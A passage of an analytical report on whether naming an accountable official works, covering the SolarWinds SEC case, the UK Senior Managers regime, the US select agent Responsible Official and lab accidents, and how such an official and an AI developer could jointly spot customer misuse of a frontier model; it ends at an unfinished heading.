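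In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy G. Brown. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) says that a narrow set of fraud claims survived, about certain statements the company had made on cybersecurity. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the remaining claims and gave up the right to bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says that the agency was using its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case, so other security chiefs can't assume that they are safe.

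The case only partly supports the worry that a named official becomes a scapegoat. SolarWinds does not seem to have sacrificed Brown to protect itself. It ended the litigation jointly with him, and its chief executive said the team had "acted with integrity throughout". But Brown spent two years as the only individual defendant in a case about the whole company's security, and no court found that he had done anything wrong.

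The SEC's claims that survived longest in the SolarWinds case concerned what investors had been told, not the failure to stop the hackers. This could encourage officials to write less down. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reported that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal assessments of risk and discourage security chiefs from recording weaknesses. They had an interest in saying so, but the fear is reasonable. If the head of research security tells the vice president about the shared logins over lunch instead of in a memo, she leaves no record that could be used against her, but the problem is probably also less likely to be fixed.

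### How the UK Senior Managers regime works

The UK tried to make responsibility clear before anything went wrong. Its Senior Managers regime has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave.

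A bank that wants to appoint a new head of operations must first make sure the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. It must also ask her employers of the past six years for references that cover any misconduct. It then applies to the regulators, who have to approve her before she takes the job permanently.

The bank must also give the regulators a Statement of Responsibilities listing what she is responsible for. Some duties come with the post, so a head of operations is responsible for the bank's technology. Others, such as overseeing outsourcing or the treatment of whistleblowers, could belong to any of several people, so the bank has to assign each duty to someone. A separate map shows how the responsibilities fit together, which makes it harder for the bank to leave a duty unassigned.

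Once in the post, the executive must take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under control and within the rules. She can delegate work but must take reasonable steps in doing so, and she must tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know. In judging what was reasonable, the PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity and how well she arranged and monitored any delegation. She is therefore not liable simply because a breach occurred in her department.

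A second layer covers less senior staff whose work could do serious harm. Their employer, rather than a regulator, has to certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. This differs from personal certification because the employer vouches for the employee, who signs nothing about the firm.

Fewer people need approval than under the old Approved Persons Regime, which the banking commission had found ineffective. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) counted about 7,850 senior management roles, whereas regulators had previously approved about 14,800 individuals. But the PRA interviewed only about 5% of candidates and had never formally refused one. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications and withdrew 98. Some firms probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, but the figures don't show how many.

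### What the regulator's survey found

In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers and received 120 responses. Of those who responded, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. Fewer senior managers, 83%, saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

The PRA also asked firms how the regime had affected particular activities.

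| Activity | Firms reporting a positive effect |
|---|---|
| Handovers between executives | 94% |
| Compliance and ethics training | 85% |
| Clarity of the board's responsibilities | 79% |
| Culture | 71% |
| Reporting of misconduct | 61% |
| Whistleblowing procedures | 47% |

Half of the firms thought the regime had made the industry more averse to risk. Some blamed this partly on uncertainty about how much they were expected to document.

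Even if all the firms that did not answer the survey had seen no improvement, about 81% of the original 140 would still have reported one. A bigger weakness than the missing answers is that the firms had a reason to sound enthusiastic, because the PRA supervises them and approves their executives. Each firm's answers also came from the senior manager in charge of introducing the regime there and from the staff who ran it, so the PRA was asking people to assess their own work. The PRA acknowledged the difficulty and wrote that the results called for caution instead of declaring the "job done".

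The survey also recorded respondents' impressions of behaviour rather than behaviour itself. Respondents could answer yes if executives took fewer reckless decisions or if they spoke more carefully in meetings. They also had to remember what behaviour had been like four years earlier.

The evaluation included some evidence from bank employees, who had less reason to please the PRA and whose views are more convincing than executives' opinions of executives. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the mix of employees in the survey changed over those years, and the improvement may have come from something else, such as the time that had passed since the financial crisis.

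Disciplinary records are harder to interpret. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers. The low number could mean that senior managers behaved well, or that firms were reluctant to discipline and report them. The PRA called the number modest and planned to look at whether its reporting rules were clear.

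The UK applied the regime to banks almost four years before it applied it to most asset managers, which allows a better test. A researcher could compare how complaints, losses or regulatory breaches changed at the two kinds of firm between 2016 and 2019. If the regime worked, these should have fallen more at banks. Banks were also adjusting to other rules that followed the financial crisis, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would not depend on executives' opinions of themselves. The PRA's evaluation did not make this comparison because it covered only banks, insurers and other firms that the PRA regulates jointly with the FCA.

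### What insiders told independent researchers

Executives may speak more freely to academics than to their regulator. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, the legal scholars Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry eight years after the regime began. Several said the regime had made decision-making more conscientious, and some reported more professionalism and clearer records of how firms reached decisions.

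Others described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risks because they fear personal liability. Some thought this "cover your back" attitude discouraged innovation. The better records and the defensive behaviour may be partly the same change, because an executive who records why she approved a loan may be thinking harder about the decision or preparing her defence.

The interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of formal enforcement meant the regime was failing. Some experts argue that its purpose is to prevent misconduct, so it shouldn't be judged by the number of punishments. This is a fair point, but it makes success hard to recognize, because few cases could mean either that the regime prevents misconduct or that it ignores it.

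Hickman and Brener also found problems with the references meant to stop bad managers from moving quietly between firms. Employers worried that former staff would sue over negative comments, so some wrote vague references. Interviewees generally thought the regime had made little difference to recruitment, and they did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money" to take senior posts. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made roles hard to fill. The fear that accountability would drive good candidates away therefore seems exaggerated, at least for well-paid jobs in an industry that is used to regulation.

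These interviews help show how the regime changes people's work, but not how common each change is. They make the PRA's 96% figure look less impressive, because a manager who started taking a lawyer to every meeting could also have reported a change in behaviour.

### The 2026 reforms

The UK government now wants to keep the personal duties but remove much of the paperwork. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, dated April 22, 2026, sets out its plans to halve the regime's burden. The plans need an act of Parliament.

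The government would remove the annual certification of lower-level staff from the law and let regulators design a lighter replacement. Regulators could allow firms to fill some senior posts by giving notice instead of waiting for approval, but anyone appointed this way would have the same duties as other senior managers. The government would also repeal the detailed legal requirements for Statements of Responsibilities and the duty to report disciplinary action over conduct breaches. Regulators could then write their own rules on both.

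A large majority of respondents to the consultation wanted the certification requirement removed from the law. Firms complained of having to do thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority disagreed, arguing that certification reinforced accountability below the top level.

Yet in 2020, 86% of firms had told the PRA that the same certification regime was mostly or always effective at promoting better behaviour. The two groups of respondents were different, and a firm can consistently think that a rule helps but costs too much. Firms may also have changed their minds with experience. The incentives had changed too, because in 2020 a regulator was asking whether its rules worked, while in 2025 a government that had promised to cut red tape was asking which rules to remove. Neither set of answers reliably measures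 what the certificates achieved.

### Fear, clarity or neither

Formal punishment is probably too rare to explain most of the changes that UK managers reported. In the almost five years to December 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals. There were about 7,850 senior roles, so that is roughly one investigation a year for every 1,500 roles, and some investigations end without a penalty. Even if every investigation led to a $2 million loss, avoiding that risk would be worth only about $1,300 a year, far less than the $40,000 that care cost the official in the invented deterrence example. The comparison is rough, because her chance of punishment would be much higher in a year when something went badly wrong. The PRA's count also leaves out cases that the FCA pursued alone.

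Managers are still afraid, as the reports of defensive behaviour show. They may overestimate the danger, or they may fear their employers more than the regulators. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut someone's bonus or other variable pay. That is about 80 a year, compared with about five PRA investigations. Firms were also nervous about hiring anyone with a bad reference. But the rules on pay are older than the Senior Managers regime, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had led to more or larger cuts.

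Clarity fits the survey answers better. More firms reported improvement in handovers than in any other activity, and a written list of responsibilities helps there by showing the new executive what she is taking on. Far fewer reported better whistleblowing procedures, which depend more on whether staff trust their managers. If firms had simply been flattering the PRA, they would probably have praised everything about equally.

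Supervisors also used the names in their ordinary work. After important meetings, the PRA increasingly wrote to firms asking which senior manager would deal with a particular risk. About 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. An executive who knows the PRA will ask about an old computer system in March has a reason to replace it even if she doesn't expect a fine. This incentive depends on supervisors following up, and interviewees described the PRA as more consistently engaged than the FCA, which they criticized for understaffing and a lack of expertise.

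This may be one reason why the effect of the American certificates is hard to find. Everyone already knew who ran each company, so a certificate did little to clarify who was responsible, though it could make a chief executive more attentive or afraid. Clarifying responsibility matters more at the drug company, where IT and the laboratory heads each assume that the other is checking the list of users.

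Fear and clarity may also have changed little. Some firms told the PRA that they had already emphasized individual accountability, so the new rules made no material difference to them. Others may have improved because of tighter pay rules or the memory of the crisis. Clarity is the most plausible explanation for better handovers and quicker answers to supervisors, but the evidence doesn't show that either improvement led to fewer serious failures.

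The 2026 reforms could help test part of this. If Parliament passes them and regulators drop the annual requirement, firms will no longer have to recertify thousands of lower-level staff each year, while senior managers will keep their personal duties. Misconduct among the lower-level staff should then rise if certification had been deterring it, and stay about the same if certification was a formality. But the government also plans to repeal the legal duty to report disciplinary action for misconduct, so unless regulators keep a similar rule, they may lose the data needed to measure any change.

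## What the Responsible Official has changed in pathogen laboratories

Every US laboratory that keeps anthrax, Ebola virus or any other select agent must name a Responsible Official, who deals with spills and missing vials.

### The program and the official's duties

In 1995 a microbiologist lied about the reasons for buying three vials of the bacterium that causes plague. Prosecutors won convictions for mail and wire fraud, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's history of itself. Congress passed a law on transfers of dangerous pathogens the next year, and in 2002 a second law extended the controls to laboratories that merely keep them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which handles threats to human health, runs the program with the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which handles threats to animals and plants. The program's annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered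 organizations, most of them universities or state and local government laboratories, and 8,902 people with permission to handle select agents.

The regulation on the Responsible Official, 42 CFR 73.9, describes the job in much more detail than OpenAI's biology addendum describes its functional lead. According to the text on FindLaw, the government must approve the official after a security check. For this check, the FBI searches electronic records for anything that bars a person from handling select agents, such as a serious criminal conviction. The check does not assess whether the candidate would be good at the job.

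Once approved, the official must know the regulations, have the authority to act for the laboratory, and ensure that it complies. She must also be physically present, not just available by phone or video, so that she can respond quickly if someone drops a vial.

At least once a year, the official must inspect, or have someone else inspect, every room where the laboratory uses or stores select agents. The laboratory must write down the results, correct any deficiencies, and keep a record of the corrections.

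The Responsible Official's other duties are narrower. If a patient's sample is found to contain a select agent, she must report it, immediately for the most dangerous agents and within seven days for the rest. Every year she must review the laboratory's methods for killing pathogens, and if one fails, she must find out why. She must also make sure staff have the numbers of two federal hotlines where they can anonymously report concerns, including any about her.

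A laboratory can also name an alternate to take over when the official is away, though the rules don't require it. Without an alternate, a laboratory would have nobody to respond to an accident during the official's vacation. This can happen even with an alternate, and inspectors cited one laboratory where both people were sometimes out of town at once.

The official can ask others to write safety plans, train staff and keep records. But she remains responsible for their work, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* (2020). A laboratory can have only one Responsible Official at a time, and the program won't approve the same person for two laboratories.

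### When leaders withhold authority

According to the manual, the official should also be able to change how the laboratory operates, and staff should recognize her authority over their work with select agents. She needs access to senior managers and control or influence over the budget, so that the laboratory pays for repairs to its containment rooms and locks. An official without influence over spending could report a faulty door every year without getting it fixed.

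Some laboratories have failed to give the Responsible Official or an alternate the authority or access the job requires. *Regulatory Guidance for New Responsible Officials (RO)* (2021), a set of training slides from the Federal Select Agent Program, includes three examples. In one, senior leaders failed to appoint someone with the authority to act and speak for the laboratory, "resulting in non-compliance with the regulations". In another, an alternate was in charge but had no control over the work with select agents. In the third, an alternate couldn't open the current safety plans or produce the required records while the official was away.

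These examples fit the view that naming an official achieves little unless the official has authority, but the slides don't show how common such cases are. Inspectors recorded no departures from the rule on authority in the 2019 and 2020 inspections that the program analyzed. Perhaps nearly all laboratories give their officials enough authority, but a lack of it is also hard for inspectors to see. If managers refuse to pay for a new door, the inspector will probably record the faulty door and not the official's lack of authority to replace it.

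The regulation sets no separate penalty for an official who does the job badly. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, the program's strongest sanctions are suspending or revoking the laboratory's registration, which stops everyone's work there with select agents. The program can also refer a laboratory to investigators who may seek fines. In 2024 it made one such referral and suspended or revoked no registrations.

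### What inspectors find

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of Inspection Report Departures* (2020) covers 176 inspections between July 2019 and May 2020. Inspectors recorded 802 departures, or instances of noncompliance, which is about 4.5 per inspection. The largest group, 348, involved biosafety problems such as cracked seals on centrifuges or missing instructions for entering a room.

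Only 39 of the 802, about 5%, concerned the official's own duties. Of those, 20 were about the yearly inspections, where laboratories had not inspected every room or had not documented the results or the corrections. Another eight concerned the review of methods for killing pathogens, and six concerned the hotline numbers.

The 5% partly reflects how inspectors classify problems, and it understates the share for which officials were responsible. An official must ensure that the laboratory follows all the rules, so a missing biosafety procedure is also partly the official's failure, but inspectors usually record it under biosafety. They cited the official's general duty to ensure compliance only three times.

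Officials also seem to miss yearly tasks, which a named person should be good at remembering. Laboratories must review their safety plans, run drills, and give staff refresher training every year. Inspectors recorded 85 departures for the plans and drills and 31 for the training. With the 20 for yearly inspections, these tasks accounted for about one in six of all departures. Some laboratories may have done the work without documenting it properly, but keeping records is also part of the official's job.

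These figures show where laboratories with an official fell short, but not how many departures they would have had without one. An average of 4.5 per inspection would be a large improvement if a typical laboratory would otherwise have had 12, but if it would have had 4.5 anyway, the official made no difference to the count.

#### Whether compliance is improving

The Federal Select Agent Program later published the number of departures per inspection for each year from 2019 to 2023 in its *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*.

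| Year | Inspections | Unannounced inspections | Departures | Departures per inspection | Serious departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 189 | 90 | 830 | 4.4 | 56 |
| 2020 | 149 | 16 | 513 | 3.4 | 34 |
| 2021 | 206 | 0 | 674 | 3.3 | 34 |
| 2022 | 198 | 4 | 658 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 2023 | 198 | 81 | 771 | 3.9 | 28 |

The program reports that the average number of departures per inspection fell from 4.2 in 2019 to 3.1 in 2023. But its totals give an average of 3.9 for 2023, so the improvement may be much smaller than reported. Serious departures, which include immediate threats to health, fell from 6.7% of the total to 3.6%. However, the number of serious departures more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, although inspectors made the same number of visits.

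One possible reason is that surprise visits resumed. Unannounced inspections rose from four in 2022 to 81 in 2023, and a laboratory that knows inspectors are coming can prepare. This can't be the whole explanation, because inspectors found 34 serious departures in 2021 without making any surprise visits.

The pandemic also led many inspectors to work remotely, so they paid more attention to plans and records and less to the rooms. An earlier set of slides, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* (2023), warned that changes in the figures "may reflect sampling and not real trends".

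Departures from the rules on the official's own duties fell from 105 in the four years to 2022, or about 26 a year, to 16 in 2023. Their share of all departures fell from 4% to about 2%. Officials may have got better at their jobs. But laboratories had to have an official in every year of the table, so the requirement can't explain why compliance rose or fell.

### When laboratories inspect themselves

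Federal inspectors usually review a laboratory's whole select agent program once every three years. Between these reviews, the main check is the yearly inspection that the Responsible Official arranges, so the quality of that inspection is a good test of what the post achieves.

The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, surveyed 21 laboratories and 24 federal inspectors in 2017 about the laboratories' internal inspections from 2013 to 2015 (*Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements*, 2018). The office chose laboratories of different sizes and types, including some that had already faced compliance action, so the results don't necessarily apply to all registered laboratories.

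Eighteen of the 21 said they had inspected every area in all three years. This is the clearest evidence that officials get a required task done. But 15 of the 24 inspectors doubted that laboratories' own inspections were always thorough enough, and seven doubted that laboratories documented them well enough. Some said laboratories saw the inspections as an administrative burden or were unwilling to report their own shortcomings.

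The watchdog then compared federal inspectors' findings at each laboratory with those from the laboratory's own inspection closest in time. The table covers the 20 laboratories that had inspected themselves at least once.

| Area of the rules | Laboratories where federal inspectors found a problem | Laboratories that found a problem themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 19 | 10 |
| Security | 18 | 3 |
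| Training | 17 | 1 |
| Records | 17 | 2 |
| Incident response | 13 | 1 |
| The official's own duties | 9 | 0 |

On average, federal inspectors found problems in five areas of the rules at each laboratory, while the laboratories themselves found problems in about one. The inspectors found problems in every area where a laboratory did.

The timing of the inspections may explain some of the difference. Six laboratories inspected themselves after the federal visit, when they may already have fixed what the inspectors found. The other 14 inspected themselves an average of 3.3 months before the visit, and new problems could have appeared in between. But so many problems in training and record-keeping are unlikely to have all begun in those few months.

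The official's own position may be part of the reason, because at 13 of the 20 laboratories she led the inspection of her own program every year. None of the laboratories found a fault in how the official did her job, but federal inspectors did at nine of them. Fourteen laboratories also warned their staff before inspecting, some two days ahead and others as much as three months. Most did so to make sure the right people would be there. Three of the laboratories that gave no warning said they wanted to see the rooms as they were on a normal day.

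No laboratory documented covering all ten areas that federal officials expected, and the average was five. The regulators deserve some of the blame, because the program had not clearly told laboratories which parts of the regulations to inspect. Of the 24 inspectors, 23 said that unclear requirements or insufficient training caused difficulties, and 11 of the 21 laboratories said that inspectors applied the requirement inconsistently.

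CDC agreed to clarify the requirement, and the program had issued a new policy by February 2019. But inspectors still found 20 departures from the yearly inspection requirement in 2019 and 2020, more than for any other of the officials' own duties. These came from at most 11% of the inspectors' visits, so most laboratories were apparently doing enough to satisfy them.

#### The laboratories that missed inspections

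One of the three laboratories that fell short had not inspected itself in three years. It said its previous Responsible Official "did not understand" the duties. Federal inspectors found 55 problems there in June 2015, compared with a median of 13 at such inspections. The laboratory then agreed to a formal plan of corrections and completed it in October 2016.

This laboratory had named an official, as the rules required, but the appointment achieved very little. The missing inspections were discovered only because someone outside the laboratory checked. The regulations already required the official to know the rules, but the FBI check did not test whether she did.

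In 2013, another laboratory inspected the room where it stored select agents but not two other rooms where staff used them. Federal inspectors recorded 98 problems at that laboratory over several visits, and it eventually replaced its Responsible Official. The third laboratory missed its 2015 inspection because of scheduling conflicts around the holidays.

In the survey, only three of the 21 laboratories said that a lack of time, people or expertise made the inspections difficult, while eight mentioned unclear requirements or insufficient training. For this task, officials seemed to need better instructions more often than extra time. But the survey covered only inspections, not the rest of the job, and did not cover whether managers ever overruled officials. Officials might also hesitate to complain about their employers to a federal watchdog.

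#### Written assurances

An official's written assurance can also fail to change what staff do. In a letter to a laboratory, released through a freedom of information request, USDA (2022) described inventory problems in January 2019, October and November 2020, and January 2021. The laboratory had inaccurate records of how many vials it had and what had happened to them. After each incident, the Responsible Official had given written assurance that the laboratory had retrained its staff.

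The official may well have been telling the truth, because people can attend training and still fail to update a freezer log. But the assurance was about training, and USDA needed to know whether the vials matched the records. A developer could make the same mistake by accepting a safety lead's promise to remind staff about shared logins without checking whether they still share them.

### Texas A&M's unreported infections

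In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught Brucella, a bacterium that can cause a long, feverish illness. Her own doctor diagnosed the infection that April, but the university did not report it to the CDC until a year later, according to Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*. Also in April 2006, a clinic told the university that three researchers had tested positive for exposure to Q fever, which is also caused by a select agent. According to the Dallas Morning News (2007), federal law required the university to report the Brucella infection and the Q fever exposures immediately.

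The cases became public because the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group for biodefense research, requested the university's records. On June 30, 2007, CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents (CIDRAP, *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*).

The university knew about the Q fever results in April 2006, but it is less clear whether its Responsible Official did. If the official knew, personal responsibility for compliance was not enough to get the cases reported. If not, the university had no reliable way to pass a medical result to the person who had to act on it.

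A university representative said the university's occupational health policy at the time did not require it to report mere exposure to Q fever. Before anyone fell ill, the official could at least have compared that policy with the federal rules, and should then have seen that they conflicted.

By April 2006 the official could still have reported the four cases, though it was too late to prevent them. A prompt report could have brought federal inspectors to the laboratory a year earlier, in time to look for the causes before anyone else became infected.

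The university as a whole bore the most visible consequences. AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) reported that CDC's order stopped select agent research across the university, including work by scientists who had nothing to do with the infections. When a House subcommittee held a hearing that October, it wanted an explanation from the university's interim president, Eddie Davis, rather than from the Responsible Official. Davis had a panel to himself, according to Inside Higher Ed.

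### CDC's own anthrax accident

CDC enforces the select agent rules, but its own laboratories must also follow them, so USDA inspects those laboratories to avoid a conflict of interest. On June 5, 2014, a scientist in CDC's bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta prepared samples from eight select agents, including anthrax, for analysis with a machine that can help identify bacteria. The scientist worked under high containment, according to the *CDC Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014). The samples then went to laboratories with fewer protections, where staff believed the bacteria were dead.

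Eight days later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate that was supposed to show that the anthrax sample was sterile. CDC told Congress that the material on the plate had been treated for only 10 minutes, while the samples that left the laboratory had been treated for 24 hours. The anthrax in those samples may therefore have been dead, but CDC couldn't be sure. More than 80 workers may have been exposed.

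An official could have insisted that nothing leave high containment until the laboratory had a tested method for killing anthrax and proving that it was dead. She could hardly have watched the scientist prepare every sample, but to impose this requirement she would have needed to know about the planned experiment and have the power to delay it.

A second federal investigation found problems that anyone walking through the rooms with a checklist could have noticed. Keys had been left in refrigerators that held anthrax, and disinfectant was past its use-by date (Begley and Morgan, 2014, *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*). A yearly inspection might still have missed these problems, because someone can leave a key in a lock the morning after. An official who visited the rooms every week would have had a much better chance of catching them.

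CDC staff also had trouble with the reporting rules. Earlier in 2014, a CDC laboratory had contaminated another flu virus with the dangerous H5N1 bird flu virus. CDC later acknowledged that poor understanding of the select agent reporting rules had helped delay the report. CDC itself enforces those rules, so having expertise and a named official somewhere in an organization doesn't ensure that its scientists know what to report.

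#### Appointing another official

CDC's review of the anthrax accident called for a "single point of accountability" on laboratory safety, according to ISHN's *CDC director releases after action report on recent anthrax incident*. CDC director Tom Frieden made Michael Bell, a senior scientist, the point person and had him report directly to Frieden.

But CDC had made a similar promise before. Roll Call's *CDC Chief Pledges to Improve Safety After Biohazard Lapses* (2014) describes a hearing at which Congressman Gregg Harper brought up a 2012 letter in which Frieden told Congress that CDC would designate a senior official to report to the director on safety. Harper asked for that official's name, and Frieden said he would provide it later.

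Frieden may have forgotten the name under questioning, but whoever held the post was supposed to report directly to him as director on safety, so he should have been able to name them. Either CDC never filled the post, and its promise produced only a letter, or it did, and the official doesn't seem to have been prominent enough for him to remember.

Bell's appointment may not have repeated the same mistake. His job covered laboratory safety across the agency, whereas a Responsible Official ensures that a laboratory follows the select agent rules. He also reported directly to Frieden, which may have given him more influence. CDC paired the appointment with stronger measures, including a moratorium on moving biological materials out of its high-containment laboratories until a working group had reviewed each laboratory. It would therefore be hard to tell how much of any later improvement in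 safety was due to Bell.

In public, Frieden answered for the accident. He told Congress that it was "completely unacceptable" and should never have happened.

### Live anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground

In May 2015 a commercial laboratory received live anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that was supposed to kill the spores before shipping them. Dugway had been sending live spores to laboratories around the country for years.

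Dugway's Responsible Official probably didn't know that any particular shipment was dangerous, because the people who sent the samples believed the spores were dead. Reading the records might not have revealed the danger either, if the test for surviving spores could easily miss them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory tests 5% of the liquid in each vial. If one spore has survived, the test has a 95% chance of missing it. If ten have survived, the chance of missing them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The official would then see a file full of negative results, all recorded accurately, despite the surviving spores.

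However, she could have learned from the tests that did find live spores, which should almost never have happened if the treatment worked. If she had counted these failures across many batches, she might have noticed that the method was unreliable, even though each failure on its own looked like a single bad batch. She could then have stopped all shipments until scientists found the cause. In 2017 regulators added duties of this kind to the official's job, requiring her to review the methods every year and investigate failures.

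Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work called the live anthrax shipment "a massive institutional failure", according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015). The CDC suspended Dugway's registration for all select agents on August 31. A U.S. Army investigation made findings about specific leaders and managers but concluded that "no individual or institution was directly responsible" for the accidental shipments.

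The UK banking commission argued that somebody must be responsible in advance, because otherwise nobody is responsible afterwards. The program's rules required Dugway to have a Responsible Official, yet the Army still reached this conclusion. The conclusion may have been fair, since an official who relies in good faith on a flawed test has not obviously done anything wrong. But it shows that assigning responsibility for compliance does not settle who is to blame for an accident, especially if the cause was a technical failure that nobody understood.

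These three cases can't show how often officials fail, because they are well known only because something went wrong. Hardly anyone hears about an official who stops an unsafe shipment. The program reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public. Officials may have contributed to that record, but so did containment equipment, vaccines, inspections and scientists' concern for their own safety.

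### The missing comparison group

The best way to measure the official's effect would be to compare laboratories that have one with similar laboratories that don't, but the program requires every registered laboratory to name one.

The figures in its 2024 annual report look like a substitute. Laboratories reported 273 releases of select agents, which include spills, needle injuries and other exposures. Registered laboratories reported 83 of them and unregistered laboratories reported 190. Afterwards, 69 people at registered laboratories received medical checks or treatment, compared with 876 at unregistered ones.

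This difference would probably be large even if no registered laboratory had an official, so it would be wrong to credit officials with it. The unregistered laboratories are mostly ones, such as hospital laboratories, that come across select agents unexpectedly. A technician may open a feverish patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained Brucella. Staff at a registered laboratory know what is in their vials and handle them behind protective barriers.

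A fairer comparison would use laboratories that deliberately work with dangerous pathogens that are not on the select agent list. They have similar equipment and staff, but federal law doesn't require them to have a Responsible Official. Their safety is hard to assess. In 2007 the GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, testified that much less was known about laboratories outside the select agent program, and that no single agency was responsible for counting all high-containment laboratories. In 2024 there was still no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties beyond the program's own rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). Many of these laboratories may also have a biosafety officer, which would make the effect of a legal requirement look smaller.

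The 2002 law led to registration, security checks, inspections and compulsory accident reports as well as the Responsible Official, so comparing accidents before and after it could not show which of these caused any improvement. Researchers face the same difficulty with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it is worse here because the new rules also changed what laboratories had to report. If laboratories had ten accidents a year before the law and reported two, then had five afterwards and reported all of them, accidents would have halved while the official count more than doubled.

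Comparing officials may be more useful. In 2024 the program approved 46 changes of Responsible Official, about one for every five registered laboratories, and it has inspection results from before and after such changes. If some officials are much better than others, departures from the rules should rise or fall when a laboratory replaces its official. Researchers could also check whether departures fall more where the new official has more authority.

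Researchers comparing a laboratory's inspections before and after it changes officials would have to choose the cases carefully. A laboratory may replace its official after a terrible inspection, as one did in the watchdog's review, and its next inspection would probably be better even if the new official were no more capable. Retirements would provide a better test, because they usually have little to do with the laboratory's latest results. Even this would show only how much the choice of official matters, because every laboratory in the comparison would have one.

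## What a named official could see and stop in an AI access program

The drug company's head of research security knows much more than the AI developer about the people who use the model, but often much less about what they ask it. She may know that a chemist has changed projects or fallen out with his manager. The developer can see that his account sent 300 requests on a Sunday. Recognizing misuse may require combining what the two organizations know.

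### One organization's access, step by step

When the company applies, the official knows what its chemists are working on, so she can tell whether the application is accurate. The developer has the results of its identity checks and can compare the company with other applicants. Neither knows what the chemists will want from the model in a year. OpenAI's biology terms limit customers to the activities in their approved applications, and the official is more likely than the developer to notice if a project goes beyond those activities.

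The company then chooses its forty users. The official can ask laboratory heads who needs the model, and she may have heard that one candidate faces a disciplinary hearing. The developer may see little more than the candidate's name and work email address, although it might also know that the candidate once tried to bypass its safeguards from a personal account. Neither the official nor the developer can know what a chemist with a clean record intends.

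Each user gets a login, and some also get an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use the model without anyone logging in. The official can keep a list of who holds which key, and the developer can see when a program uses one. If two chemists in the same office share a login, both the official and the developer will probably attribute their combined use to one person.

Once work starts, the developer can see more than the official. Its software can check each request as it arrives and block some of them. The official sees requests only if her company records them and lets her read the records. After a chemist copies an answer into a notebook and tries it in the lab, the developer can no longer see how it is used, and the official may not be able to either.

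Access to old requests changed during 2026. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, because someone can spread sophisticated misuse over many sessions and accounts. Many companies found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. In response, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that can keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software searches the records for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings straight to the customer, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the records. For a company's security team, this means "the alert queue is now yours to staff", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and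 Fable 5.1* that OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts a month earlier.

Under Anthropic's system, the drug company's own staff may be the only people who look at a warning. That makes a competent official much more valuable, but if she is on vacation without a deputy, a warning could sit unread for two weeks. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from fall 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic keeping any of their data. During that time, neither Anthropic nor the company could review a suspicious month unless the company kept its own records.

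When a chemist leaves the company, its personnel department knows that day, but the developer finds out only if someone closes the account. An official who gets a weekly list of leavers can make sure the account is closed. An API key is easier to forget because it may be inside a program that keeps running after its author has gone. If the chemist kept a copy of the key at home, neither the official nor the developer will know until somebody uses it.

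Either the official or the developer may be the first to suspect misuse. A colleague may tell the official that a chemist keeps asking about something outside his project, or the developer may notice a pattern across several accounts whose requests look harmless individually. The official can then tell the developer whether the questions come from an approved toxicology study, and the developer can check whether another customer has sent the same sequence of requests.

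OpenAI's biology terms require the customer to report suspected misuse, but do not require OpenAI to tell the lead what it has noticed. A report can also include only what the company has found. If the official and the developer both miss something, neither will report it.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

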